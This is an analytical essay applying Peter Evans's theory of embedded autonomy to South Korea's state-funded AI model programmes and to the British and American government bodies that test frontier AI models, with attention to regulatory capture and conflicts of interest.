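# Peter Evans's embedded autonomy, applied to AI regulators and AI industrial policy

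## What Evans argued and what his evidence shows

Embedded autonomy, a concept from the sociology of economic development, describes a government bureaucracy that has close working ties to private industry and enough internal coherence to set its own goals. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans used the concept to explain why some governments succeeded in building new industries after the Second World War while others failed or did harm. His main cases were South Korea, Brazil and India, and much of his evidence came from their computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s. Governments face a related problem today with artificial intelligence (AI). Officials who finance AI companies or test their models need to learn what the companies know without coming to serve the companies' interests.

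### The question

In the 1980s, the debate over states and economies was mostly about how much states should intervene. A school that Evans calls neo-utilitarian argued for less. In its view, officials can create rents, meaning profits that exist only because a rule keeps competitors out, and firms will lobby or pay for them. Officials and firms then both want to keep the arrangement going, and nobody builds anything new. Evans thought this debate was sterile because every modern state shapes its economy somehow. He asked instead what kind of involvement works and what sort of state can carry it out.

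Two of Evans's examples show why the amount of state intervention is a poor guide to its results. In the 1960s President Park Chung Hee of South Korea wanted a large steel plant. Foreign experts said this made no sense because the country had neither iron ore nor coking coal. His government founded the steelmaker POSCO anyway, at a cost of $3.6 billion, and it became one of the cheapest producers in the world. In 1985 an Indian company asked to close a polluting, loss-making textile mill in New Delhi. The city administration refused, to protect the workers. Four years later it was still refusing, although by then the workers wanted the severance pay they would get if the mill closed. The Korean government intervened far more than the Delhi officials, who were only enforcing rules, and it got far better results. Evans does not conclude that more intervention is better, because the industries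 and the bureaucracies also differed.

### Why each half fails alone

Autonomy, as Evans uses the term, is an agency's ability to form and pursue public goals that neither firms nor individual officials dictate. It depends on the features the German sociologist Max Weber considered essential to bureaucracy: recruitment on merit, predictable long-term careers and a shared professional identity. South Korea had a long tradition of this kind of bureaucracy, but politicians could still undermine it. Under President Syngman Rhee in the 1950s, only about 4 percent of entrants to the higher civil service came in through the examination. Rhee financed his rule with donations from businessmen, and favour-seeking was rampant. Park, who took power in a coup in 1961, quintupled the share of entrants recruited by examination and restored promotion from within. Only about 2 percent of candidates passed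 the examination.

Embeddedness means that officials and firms regularly exchange information and negotiate policy through institutional channels. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had "deliberation councils" where officials and business people worked on policy together, and some of its deputy directors may have spent most of their time with company staff. Many officials retired into jobs in industry, but a committee inside the ministry assigned those jobs, which presumably gave serving officials less reason to court any one firm.

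A coherent bureaucracy without such ties does not know what industry can do and has nobody to carry out its plans. Park began by threatening businessmen with trials and confiscation, and his regime marched leading industrialists through the streets, but he soon realised that he needed their managers.

Ties without coherence fail in a different way, because a weak agency with close ties to firms simply passes on their wishes. Evans illustrates this with a contrasting case, the textile industry in Taiwan. In the early 1950s the official K. Y. Yin wanted a local textile industry, but no local investor would risk starting one. His scheme supplied the mills with raw cotton, advanced their working capital and bought everything they made. Output grew by 200 percent in three years. Many governments have done something similar and ended up with a pampered industry. Taiwan's officials instead lowered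 the protection over time and made export quotas depend on quality and price, which no group of protected firms would have asked for. Discipline of this kind, the ability to withdraw support from firms that miss agreed targets, is hard to impose on firms that have grown comfortable, and scholars have since disputed why Korean firms accepted it.

At that point, in his words, "the distinction between embeddedness and capture disappears". Regulatory capture occurs when a public agency comes to favor the interests of the firms it oversees. This can happen without bribes or promised jobs. An agency that depends on firms for its knowledge can come to see the industry as those firms do, which is known as informational capture.

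### Four countries, four combinations

Crossing the two halves gives a simple grid.

| | Institutional ties to industry | Few institutional ties to industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent bureaucracy** | South Korea under Park: joint projects with large firms, and pressure on them to perform | India: an elite civil service that distrusted business |
| **Incoherent bureaucracy** | Brazil: many links to business, a fragmented state | Zaire under Mobutu: offices for sale, society deliberately disorganised |

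Real countries don't fit Evans's categories exactly. He treats South Korea and Zaire as near-opposites, with India and Brazil in between. South Korea is his developmental state, one that successfully promotes industrial change. Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is his predatory state, whose officials extract wealth from society and give almost nothing back. President Mobutu filled the most lucrative posts with about fifty trusted kinsmen. After fifteen years of his rule, by one estimate, only 6,000 miles remained of a road network that had once run to 90,000. Evans argues that Zaire had hardly any bureaucracy, because no system of rules or careers restrained officials from selling their offices. His account contradicts the common view that such failures come from too much bureaucracy.

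India is harder to classify. Its civil service exam admitted 80 of 12,000 candidates, which made it more selective than South Korea's. But the typical senior official was an Anglophile with socialist leanings who had little in common with the businessmen he dealt with, and the two sides seldom worked on joint projects. The bureaucracy was also becoming less coherent. Chief executives in the petrochemical industry stayed in their jobs for about fifteen months on average, and field researchers found that corruption was endemic.

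Brazil fits the table worst. A Brazilian president could appoint between 15,000 and 100,000 people, and officials changed agencies every four or five years. Links to business were plentiful but mostly personal, running between small sets of industrialists and particular officials, so the table's label "institutional" is too generous for the country as a whole. A few sectors, such as petrochemicals, belong with South Korea in the table because a competent state company was at the center of a dense and durable network of firms.

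Taiwan is a more awkward case for Evans because its government had much thinner ties to private business than South Korea's and still did very well. Evans answers that officials visited firms constantly and that state-owned companies supplied some of the missing ties. He may be right, but his answer leaves unclear how much embeddedness is enough, and he offers no scale for measuring it.

### Four roles

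Structure gives a state the capacity to act. What its agencies then do falls, in this scheme, into four roles.

A *custodian* makes rules that mainly restrict what firms may do, as India's licensing system did when it controlled how much of each product a company could make. A *demiurge*, named after the maker of the material world in Greek philosophy, produces ordinary goods itself through state-owned companies, on the assumption that private firms cannot. *Midwifery* uses tariffs, subsidies or a guaranteed buyer to help new firms start or to draw existing ones into a new industry; Yin's cotton scheme is the classic case. *Husbandry* helps existing firms advance as technology changes, for instance by sharing the cost of research.

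Evans expected midwifery followed by husbandry to work better than any mix that relied on policing or state production. Both roles make use of what private firms can do and require less of the bureaucracy. He did not think this held everywhere. POSCO was a great success as a demiurge, or state producer, in an industry whose technology changed slowly enough for a state company to master it. Husbandry also carries a higher risk of capture, because by then there are established firms with a direct interest in policy.

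### Computers in Brazil, India and South Korea

Evans tested these expectations on the computer industry because the conventional view was that developing countries had almost no chance in it. He read the existing scholarship, government documents and statistics, but he learned what went on inside the state mainly from interviews with dozens of current and former officials. He also talked to company executives. People in such positions have reasons to flatter themselves, so he compared accounts from different parts of the bureaucracy.

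Brazil's policy began in an obscure bureau called CAPRE, which the government set up in 1972 to rationalise its own use of computers. When the oil crisis left the country short of foreign exchange, CAPRE gained control over computer imports. Its young engineers, some trained at Berkeley and Stanford, saw that CAPRE could now decide who built computers in Brazil, because nobody could build one there without imported parts. In 1976 IBM proposed to make a minicomputer in Brazil. CAPRE turned it down, held a competition, and in 1977 gave the market for small machines to Brazilian firms using licensed foreign technology. By the mid to late 1980s Brazil had a locally owned hardware industry worth billions of dollars.

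CAPRE's successor, the Special Secretariat for Informatics (SEI), struggled to make sure that firms in the protected market developed their own technology and did not copy or secretly license foreign designs. It could not keep up, because it never employed more than a few dozen professionals and the hardware market alone had well over a hundred firms. Nor could it easily expose firms that broke the rules, because the protected firms, including the rule-breakers, were its main political supporters. Companies that followed the rules and paid for real research felt like fools. Entrepreneurs who dealt with SEI generally thought it clean, so bribery does not explain these problems.

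In India the Department of Electronics licensed private computer makers while protecting a state-owned one, the Electronic Corporation of India Ltd (ECIL). The same circle of scientists had shaped both the department and ECIL. The department ignored a panel's 1972 recommendation to license a dozen applicants to make minicomputers. From 1971 to 1978 ECIL produced fewer than a hundred systems and sold four of them to private customers. The department later changed, and one of its veterans was a main author of the 1984 and 1986 rules that let in more firms and imports. Those rules reduced the department's power, and neo-utilitarians would not expect an official to write them. Local firms soon far outsold ECIL in personal computers, but India's best prospects turned out to be in software.

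South Korean officials started later and had stronger firms to work with. Cheap loans and protection in earlier decades had helped create the chaebol, large business conglomerates, and two of them were already electronics manufacturers of international standing. By the mid-1980s Samsung was making memory chips, but it was not clear that Korean firms could follow the Japanese to the next generation, the 4-megabit chip. A government laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), organised a joint project in which the companies did the research themselves. ETRI paid out loans on generous terms to each company according to its progress. The teams met once a month to compare progress without giving away secrets, so a company that was falling behind found out at once, in front of its rivals.

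The loans were small by industry standards, with estimates ranging from $30 million to $200 million. The companies said they would have pursued the 4-megabit chip eventually and that the project sped this up, which is a modest but believable effect. By 1992 Samsung ranked third in the world in memory chips. Korean husbandry also had failures. A project to computerise the national pension system broke down, reportedly with a million bugs, and the health ministry used an IBM mainframe instead.

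The gap between the three countries is clearest in research spending. South Korea's rose from 0.4 percent of national product in 1970 to 1.9 percent in 1987. India's rose from 0.4 to 1.0 percent, and Brazil's was still at 0.6 percent. By the late 1980s, private firms paid for about 80 percent of South Korea's research, while the state still paid for at least 70 percent of Brazil's.

Three countries are too few to show how much of this was caused by state structure. South Korea began with stronger companies, and IBM was much less of an obstacle there than in Brazil, where it had operated for almost fifty years before entering South Korea. Evans attributes the strong companies to the state's earlier midwifery. That is fair, but the same causal question then applies a decade earlier.

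### Firms that outgrow their sponsors

Evans was surprised that the relationship between officials who granted protection and the computer firms that depended on it did not last, although neo-utilitarian theory predicts that such relationships will be stable. Protection made local companies attractive partners for the multinationals it had kept out, and by the end of the 1980s alliances between them were multiplying. Itautec in Brazil negotiated with IBM, HCL in India formed a joint venture with Hewlett-Packard, and Goldstar in South Korea looked to AT&T for chip technology.

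A firm with such a partner could rely on the partner's technology and worldwide sales, so it had less need for a ministry. In Brazil no politically effective group still argued for state support of the industry, and the government let the market's protection lapse in 1992. Even in South Korea the largest chaebol increasingly believed that they could manage without state institutions. Evans thought firms in all three countries still needed help to avoid falling into low-profit work, so political support for state involvement was declining too early. He admitted that his framework had not predicted this.

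Officials have leverage over firms partly because the firms need their agency, and successfully promoting the industry removes that need. This finding is uncomfortable for any agency that relies on industry's goodwill.

### Is the argument circular?

An obvious objection to Evans's argument is that it is circular. If an analyst infers that South Korea had embedded autonomy because it succeeded, and that Zaire lacked it because it collapsed, the concept cannot explain either outcome.

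Evans saw the danger. His defence is to describe bureaucracies by facts that do not depend on growth, such as how people get government jobs and how long they stay. The most persuasive comparisons hold the country fixed. South Korea under Rhee and under Park is one. Another comes from Brazil's development plan of the 1950s. Projects under special executive groups, with money from a development bank that recruited by examination, met 102 percent of their targets. Projects left to the traditional bureaucracy met 32 percent. (Politicians may have given the easier projects to the better agencies, so some of that gap could be selection.)

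In 1999, four years after the book, Evans and James Rauch of the University of California, San Diego, published a wider test, *Bureaucracy and Growth*. They scored the core economic agencies of 35 developing countries on a "Weberianness Scale", which measures how far an agency recruits on merit and offers predictable, rewarding careers. They found that countries with more Weberian agencies had significantly faster economic growth between 1970 and 1990. *Bureaucratic Effects*, a working paper that reused their data to study poverty, calls the relationship strong.

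This answers part of the objection, since the scale describes hiring and careers, not growth. But it tests only autonomy. The scale doesn't record whether officials have working ties to firms, so the result supports Weber more than it supports embedded autonomy. India also shows that a difficult civil service exam does not guarantee industrial development. Some other national trait could also produce both good bureaucracy and growth, which would explain the correlation across countries. A 2020 paper with the same main title, *Bureaucracy and Growth*, set out to reassess the claim partly for that reason. The case studies remain the main evidence for embeddedness.

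### From promoting an industry to policing one

The agencies that Evans judges successful were trying to make an industry grow, whereas a safety regulator's job is to find faults in products and sometimes to stop them. In the computer study, Evans measures policing by industrial growth, and it does badly. But a regulator that delays a dangerous product has done its job even if the industry grows more slowly. The poor results for custodians are therefore weak evidence about whether safety rules are worth having.

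The account of how policing failed is more useful, though applying it to safety goes beyond the computer study. SEI had too few people for its caseload and depended politically on the companies it was supposed to catch. A safety agency could easily have both problems. It would also lack the advantages Korean officials had in dealing with the chaebol. Both sides wanted better chips, which gave the companies a reason to be frank, and the officials controlled loans the companies wanted. A company whose product is under examination gains from a lenient verdict and holds most of the evidence. Close ties would still bring the regulator knowledge, but without a common project it would have to rely more on its own coherence.

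The last chapter of the book suggests one remedy. In South Korea, embeddedness meant ties to industrial capital alone, which left out labour and other groups. If firms distance themselves from the agencies that helped them succeed, an agency with no other allies is weak. Evans therefore asks whether ties to several social groups would last better. He looks at social-democratic Austria and at Kerala, an Indian state that had a strong agrarian communist movement and that his student Patrick Heller had studied. He thinks both cases indicate that broader ties may support economic change more robustly in the long run, although he calls the evidence only suggestive. Neither case concerns a safety regulator. For a regulator of that kind, the equivalent would be regular channels to outside researchers, workers and the people exposed to the risk, so that the companies it examines were not its only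 source of information or political support.

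## South Korea's industrial policy for AI

South Korea is once more using public money, selected firms and deadlines to try to enter an industry that foreign companies lead. Evans studied this kind of industrial promotion, so his terms should apply here if they apply anywhere in AI. They describe the beginning of the programme well, but by late 2026 the ministry in charge had grown uneasy about disciplining firms that fall short.

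### A contest for public computing

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the programme in June 2025 to pay for foundation models, large AI models that other companies can adapt to many uses. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the goal was to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models. Teams had to design and train their models in South Korea and could not start from a foreign model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In return, the ministry gave them funding, data and access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for training.

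The ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to narrow them to two through evaluations roughly every six months. After the first cut, it opened an extra place, which the startup Motif Technologies won. The last column below gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside benchmark, as reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

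| Team | Entered | Position in late 2026 | Outside index, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | August 2025 | Third round | 31 |
| SK Telecom | August 2025 | Third round | 35 |
| Upstage | August 2025 | Third round | 37 |
| Motif Technologies | 2026 | Out, August 2026 | 47 |
| Naver Cloud | August 2025 | Out, January 2026 | – |
| NC AI | August 2025 | Out, January 2026 | – |

Motif finished last in the August round even though it led the index by ten points. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user reviews for 25, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026), an account of the ministry's briefing. The ministry called Motif's model technically strong but less usable than the others. The gap between the first and last teams was 4 points on benchmarks, 2.4 with the experts and 5 with the users. Motif's lead on the index can therefore have given it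 an advantage of no more than 4 points out of 100.

That may be a sensible weighting, since a national model that few people find useful is a poor return on public money. But the ministry did not publish the teams' individual scores, saying that doing so could hurt the companies. Motif objected and asked for its detailed scores, and the contest continued without Motif. Outsiders cannot check why a company lost, whereas companies in the 4-megabit chip project knew their standing.

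A contest also disciplines teams less strictly than it appears to, because it eliminates the lowest-ranked team and keeps the others, regardless of how close each is to the target. In August, no team scored above 30 of the 40 benchmark points.

Spending was modest at first. Each surviving team received about 1,000 GPUs for the second half of 2026, which would cost some 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent. The business daily 헤럴드경제's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’* (2026) put total spending at about 200 billion won by September. That is roughly $150 million, which, without adjusting for inflation, is within the range of estimates for the loans behind the 4-megabit chip.

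### Second thoughts about elimination

In September 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, defended the programme in a Facebook post. He cited Stanford University's AI Index, which ranked South Korea third in the world for notable AI models in 2025, with eight. He also admitted that many Korean workplaces were using Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bae wanted officials to focus less on eliminating contenders and more on helping more of them grow, according to *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다"* (서, 2026). GPUs had been scarce when the ministry designed the contest but had since become easier to get.

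A few days later his vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the contest had stigmatized the companies it eliminated. He also announced a much larger project, which Nam (2026) describes in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The government would invest 4.7 trillion won in a frontier model (one near the limit of current capability). Of this, 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 GPUs and the rest for training data. Companies would have to match the investment. On 2 December the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget with 9.4 trillion won for AI, including 4.6 trillion for the new model, according to 김 (2026) in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*.

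Ryu said the ministry had asked the competing companies whether more GPUs and more competition would be enough, and they answered that competing at the frontier would take an approach like the new project, which pools resources. Embeddedness is meant to work this way, and the advice was probably right, because 1,000 GPUs per team is a small allocation for a frontier model. The advice also suited the companies, which had all been risking a public defeat. The companies still competing also have a say in how they are judged. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, quotes an official who said the ministry was drawing up the third-round criteria in consultation with the three remaining teams.

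None of this amounts to capture. The Korean officials Evans studied negotiated with firms constantly, and their autonomy depended on whether they could still refuse them something. The ministry still plans to hold the third round and drop one of the three, though the round has slipped from the end of 2026 to February 2027. The outlook after that is less clear. Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes a Korea University professor who doubts that anyone will want the older project's models if the new one succeeds.

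Discipline will be harder in the frontier project. A ministry can drop one contestant and still have the others, but if the government owns part of the only national frontier company, withdrawing support would mean writing off its own investment. Staged payments tied to published milestones would help. In October officials had not yet settled the project's structure or any such payment terms.

### Executives in public office

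President Lee Jae-myung's government recruited people who already knew the industry, whereas the officials Evans described learned about industry by dealing with it over long careers. In June 2025 Lee appointed Ha Jung-woo, the head of AI at the internet company Naver, as the first presidential secretary for AI. Bae, the new science minister, came from LG. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit* notes that the two men had led the country's two largest language-model projects, and that startup founders feared policy would favour Naver and LG.

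In January 2026, while Ha was still in office, the ministry dropped Naver Cloud from the contest because its model broke the rule on domestic development by using components from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is the best evidence of autonomy in this case, since officials enforced a rule against a company whose former executive was advising the president. It helped that anyone could check compliance by comparing the published model files, whereas a judgement about "usability" leaves much more room for favouritism.

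Upstage is a harder case. Ha had advised the startup since 2021 and received shares in it. According to the company's account in Jun (2026), *Upstage IPO faces scrutiny after Han Dong-hoon's election victory*, when Ha took office he returned 4,444 unvested shares to its chief executive at the nominal price of 100 won each and put 5,556 into a blind trust. While he was in office, Upstage won its place in the contest and a government-backed fund invested 560 billion won in it. Han Dong-hoon, who defeated Ha in a parliamentary by-election in June 2026, called this a serious conflict of interest. A lawyer close to Han suggested that the chief executive might only be holding the returned shares until Ha left public office. The complaint rests on the dates and the share transfer, and Jun reports no instance of Ha intervening in the selection. The blind trust offered limited protection against a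 conflict of interest, however, because Ha knew what went into it.

LG's survival raises a similar doubt, because the minister used to work at LG and its team had the lowest index score of the four in August. Experts and users awarded most of the points, so the result doesn't prove that he favored the company. The ministry could settle the question by publishing the scores.

People have continued to move between companies and government. In June 2026 the president nominated Han Seong-sook, a former Naver chief executive, as prime minister (The News International, *South Korea picks former Naver CEO to lead its AI transformation*, 2026). *하정우, 국가AI전략위로* (장, 2026) reported that a manager at Amazon Web Services was the choice for Ha's old post. By the end of August Ha was back in government as standing vice chairman of the president's AI council, and was calling for a review of the foundation-model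 project.

Appointments like these bring in current knowledge quickly. But Ha lasted about ten months in his first post, and people who come from companies may expect to return to them. Autonomy then depends on the permanent officials below them and on the written record, which is patchy. 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐*, reports Bae's admission that some of the planning meetings for the frontier project had no minutes. The article also reports that Bae told parliament in October he had first thought of giving the project to the contest's two winners. He switched to an open call and to equity because handing 10,000 GPUs to chosen firms would look like favouritism.

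### What the public keeps

The government bargained most weakly over the National AI Computing Center, which is meant to give startups and universities affordable computing. It first planned for public institutions to own 51 percent of the center, but two tenders failed. Kim (2026) explains in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* that private investors would have paid for much of the construction and for hardware that loses value quickly, while remaining minority shareholders. The government reopened the tender in September 2025 with a public stake below 30 percent and looser obligations to use Korean chips. The only bidder was a consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's computing-services company, which signed in May 2026. Public institutions hold 29 percent of the center and Samsung SDS holds 30 percent.

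A minority stake can still protect the public if the contract is good. But the government has not disclosed how many directors the public side appoints, which decisions need its consent, or how much capacity the centre must keep for startups and universities when better-paying customers want it. Kim adds, however, that the signed agreements may contain strong protections.

The terms for GPUs have moved in the same direction. In 2025 the government paid for 13,136 of them and let the cloud companies that host them keep 20 percent for their own business. In the 2026 purchase of 9,704, the companies' share was 34 percent. The two purchases involve different chips and hosting costs, so the comparison is rough.

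The models' licences determine what other Korean companies gain from them. Anyone may adapt SK Telecom's A.X K1 and sell the result. Upstage allows this too, if the adapted model keeps the Solar name. LG permits commercial use of K-EXAONE, but a company needs a separate agreement with LG to supply an adapted copy to, for example, a hospital. The state subsidised all three teams and did not require a common licence.

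Low public ownership fits Evans's model, since the cheap loans of earlier decades also left the companies in private hands. But this time investors could turn the state down twice and wait for better terms.

### Why firms accept discipline

Two critics of Evans think he gives the bureaucracy too much credit. The sociologist Vivek Chibber argues in *Locked in Place* (2003) that Korean firms accepted discipline in the 1960s because the export strategy suited them. Japanese companies were helping them enter the American market, and the Korean firms needed a state that could coordinate the effort. Indian firms had a protected home market and wanted subsidies without conditions. After independence they organised to block a planning agency that could have imposed such conditions.

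The best reply to Chibber is that Park took control of the banks in 1961, before exports became the centre of his strategy, so the state had the means to discipline firms before they consented. Even a company that supports performance targets in general can ask for leniency when it misses its own, and a competent official then has to check its figures and refuse. Chibber is still right that a capable ministry will struggle if firms see no profit in what it asks of them, as the failed tenders for the computing centre show.

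His argument also exposes a gap in the AI programme. Park's officials could judge Korean firms by their exports, a measure that was hard to fake because foreign customers had no reason to favour those firms. The new AI models are mainly for domestic use, so exports can't serve as the main measure of their performance. One professor quoted by 김 wants the government to become the first customer for Korean AI. This is classic midwifery and would help young companies build a sales record, but sales to a guaranteed buyer are weak evidence of quality. Competition from the free Chinese models may be a better test, since private companies can choose them instead.

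The political scientist David Kang, in *Crony Capitalism* (2002), disputes the view that the state stood above business. He argues that corruption was widespread under Park, with companies paying politicians and politicians steering cheap credit to companies. Corruption did not ruin the economy, in his account, because a strong regime and a few large conglomerates were mutual hostages, each able to hurt the other badly enough to stop it from taking everything.

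Evans can accept much of this. His argument requires competent economic agencies, and it can hold even if the president takes donations. Kang himself describes Park using some ministries for patronage while protecting the ones that ran the economy. A standoff between two greedy parties also explains why the damage was limited, but not why the loans produced steel and memory chips, which required someone to choose projects and monitor them.

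Still, Kang's account may fit the frontier project better. The government will need the few companies that can build such a model, and those companies will need the government's GPUs. Bae has told parliament that failure could seriously affect the whole economy. Because the government is also the companies' largest backer, his statement gives them good reason to expect more money if they fall behind.

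### Have the chaebol outgrown the state?

Evans expected a state that promoted industry successfully to lose some of its hold over firms. *Economic statecraft at the frontier*, a study of South Korea's policy on intelligent robots since 2003, rejects this view, saying that embedded autonomy has "a use-by date built into it". Its account begins with an appointment much like Ha's. Two days after taking office, President Roh Moo-hyun phoned Chin Daeje, the president of Samsung Electronics, and asked him to become minister of information and communication.

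Chin's ministry wanted the chaebol to lead in service robots, which work in homes, schools and hospitals. The chaebol refused, even after direct appeals, because they preferred to follow proven technologies and move production to China. Officials turned to smaller firms. They funded consortia of these firms and public research institutes, tested prototypes with schools, post offices and the police, looked for further customers, and helped the firms find finance while they waited for a market. By 2006 more than 30 companies and 1,000 researchers were taking part. A 2008 law then required every government to publish a five-year plan for the industry, so that the policy would survive elections. The chaebol eventually joined as competition from China grew.

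The study explains this through "governed interdependence", a term from the political scientist Linda Weiss. The state works through private firms but controls the goals and the rules of participation, and international competition keeps giving firms new reasons to want the state's help. This corrects Evans on one point, because a company that has outgrown state help in one technology may need it again in the next. The study is less convincing as evidence that the policy worked. Chin's ministry promised a robot in every household by 2020, which did not happen, and the chaebol's return shows only that they saw something to gain.

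The AI programme provides evidence for both Weiss and Evans. As Weiss would expect, companies still need the state. LG and SK Telecom entered a contest in which officials could embarrass them, and the companies told the ministry that frontier AI would take a pooled effort with public funding. But for the computing centre, the government kept its goals and rewrote the rules of participation until it got a bidder. Evans was right that success would make firms harder to command, though they still work with the state.

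### The American contrast

The United States has taken ownership with fewer conditions. In August 2025 the government agreed to acquire about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using subsidies it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. Much of that money had depended on progress in building factories, but Intel disclosed that the new agreement removed earlier project milestones and brought forward $5.7 billion in cash. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy more shares at a fixed price if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business, but that condition concerns who owns the factories, not how well they perform. Intel therefore faces less discipline than the Korean teams. The deal was not predatory in Evans's sense, however troubling it was that President Trump had publicly demanded the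 resignation of Intel's chief executive two weeks earlier. A predatory state gives almost nothing back, whereas Intel received the cash, and the shares belong to the government rather than to any official.

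## The British and American bodies that test AI models

Government agencies that test AI models for danger have much less to offer or withhold than South Korea's science ministry, which could hand out GPUs and drop a company that disappointed it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), both depend on frontier AI companies for access. Evans never studied agencies like these, but his terms help explain why two bodies with the same origin now differ so much.

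Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The American body took its present name in the second half of 2026.

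| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ties to frontier AI companies** | Voluntary tests before release; a research agreement with Google DeepMind | Voluntary sharing of details about models |
| **Recruitment and careers** | Specialists who accept less than company pay | Staff departures; no permanent director since July 2026 |
| **Legal powers** | None to demand a model | Companies take part by consent |
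| **Freedom from firms and politicians** | Part of a government department; publishes research | Part of the Commerce Department; no longer publishes evaluations |
| **Yearly budget** | About $80 million | $10 million |

### Hiring from the companies

To test frontier models well, AISI needs people whom the companies would also like to hire. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government on lower salaries than private firms pay. Two of its senior recruits, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI, and Irving had also worked at Google DeepMind. The Civil Service Commission, the watchdog for merit recruitment, helped AISI with its hiring, and in January 2026 it published an account of its support for urgent and specialist recruitment.

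A special route into government is compatible with a Weberian bureaucracy if it selects people for their ability. Careers at AISI fit that model less well, because a specialist who takes a pay cut to join has good reason to leave after a few years, and the obvious next employer is a company that AISI tests. Japan's MITI could assign its retiring officials jobs in industry, but British officials cannot decide who OpenAI hires.

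AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, had a more immediate conflict of interest. He was a technology investor who owned shares in companies within the scope of AISI and the taskforce that preceded it, which he also led. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, last updated in February 2025, he sold his stakes in Anthropic and two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold them at their value in June 2023, when he took the post, so he gained nothing from any later rise. He arranged to make no personal profit from his shares in a fourth company, Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions where he had a financial interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with his other businesses.

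These terms were stricter than the blind trust that held Ha Jung-woo's Upstage shares in South Korea, because Hogarth no longer owned most of the shares in question. But he remained a general partner at the venture capital firm Plural. He promised to take no part in its decisions on companies directly within AISI's scope. How well this works depends on how that scope is defined.

The British government can treat such a conflict very differently, as a case at the neighbouring agency ARIA shows. ARIA invests public money in ambitious research, and its chair is Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. In 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI, the MP Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether the government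 would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by recusal. Less is at stake than at AISI, because ARIA doesn't test Anthropic's models. Still, Clifford expected to keep his post while working for Anthropic, whereas AISI's chair had to give up a shareholding in the company.

### What goodwill buys

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased models because companies choose to share them. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Evans would recognise these as working ties to industry, and they have produced results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use AISI's testing software, Inspect.

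The vulnerabilities are good evidence of technical skill, but they come from the part of the work where AISI and the companies want the same thing. A developer would generally like to hear about a flaw while it can still fix it quietly. Their interests diverge when the tester thinks that a model should not be released, or that the public should know about a problem the company considers minor. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

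Reliance on goodwill could also limit what AISI is willing to publish. Its officials know they will need access to the next model too, and a harsh report on this one could lose them that access. They therefore have a reason to soften the wording or raise the matter in private, even if nobody threatens them. This is an argument from incentives, and it is hard to check because outsiders cannot see what officials delete from a draft.

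One defence of AISI's tact is that it helps the institute see models before their release. No British law gives anyone access to an unreleased model, and a blunter agency might be shown fewer of them. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could attach conditions to selling AI in Britain, but it would have more trouble forcing an American company to show British officials a model not yet on sale anywhere.

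Events in September 2026 gave some support to both sides. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a simpler reason, "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

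AISI got its access back after 17 days, when the administration dropped its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. Although 17 days is a short interruption for a research programme, a company can release a model in less time, and AISI can then test only what the public already has.

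Goodwill proved fragile, as the critics feared, but a British statute would not have solved this problem, because the companies would have faced a legal demand from the British government and a contrary request from their own. The episode also shows a limit of Evans's framework, which is mostly about a state and the firms on its own territory, whereas AISI's closest working partners answer first to another state.

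AISI can do some of its work without anyone's permission. For example, it has measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. No company can cut off this source of knowledge, but AISI learns little from it about what the leading companies are about to release.

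### A regulator separate from the tester

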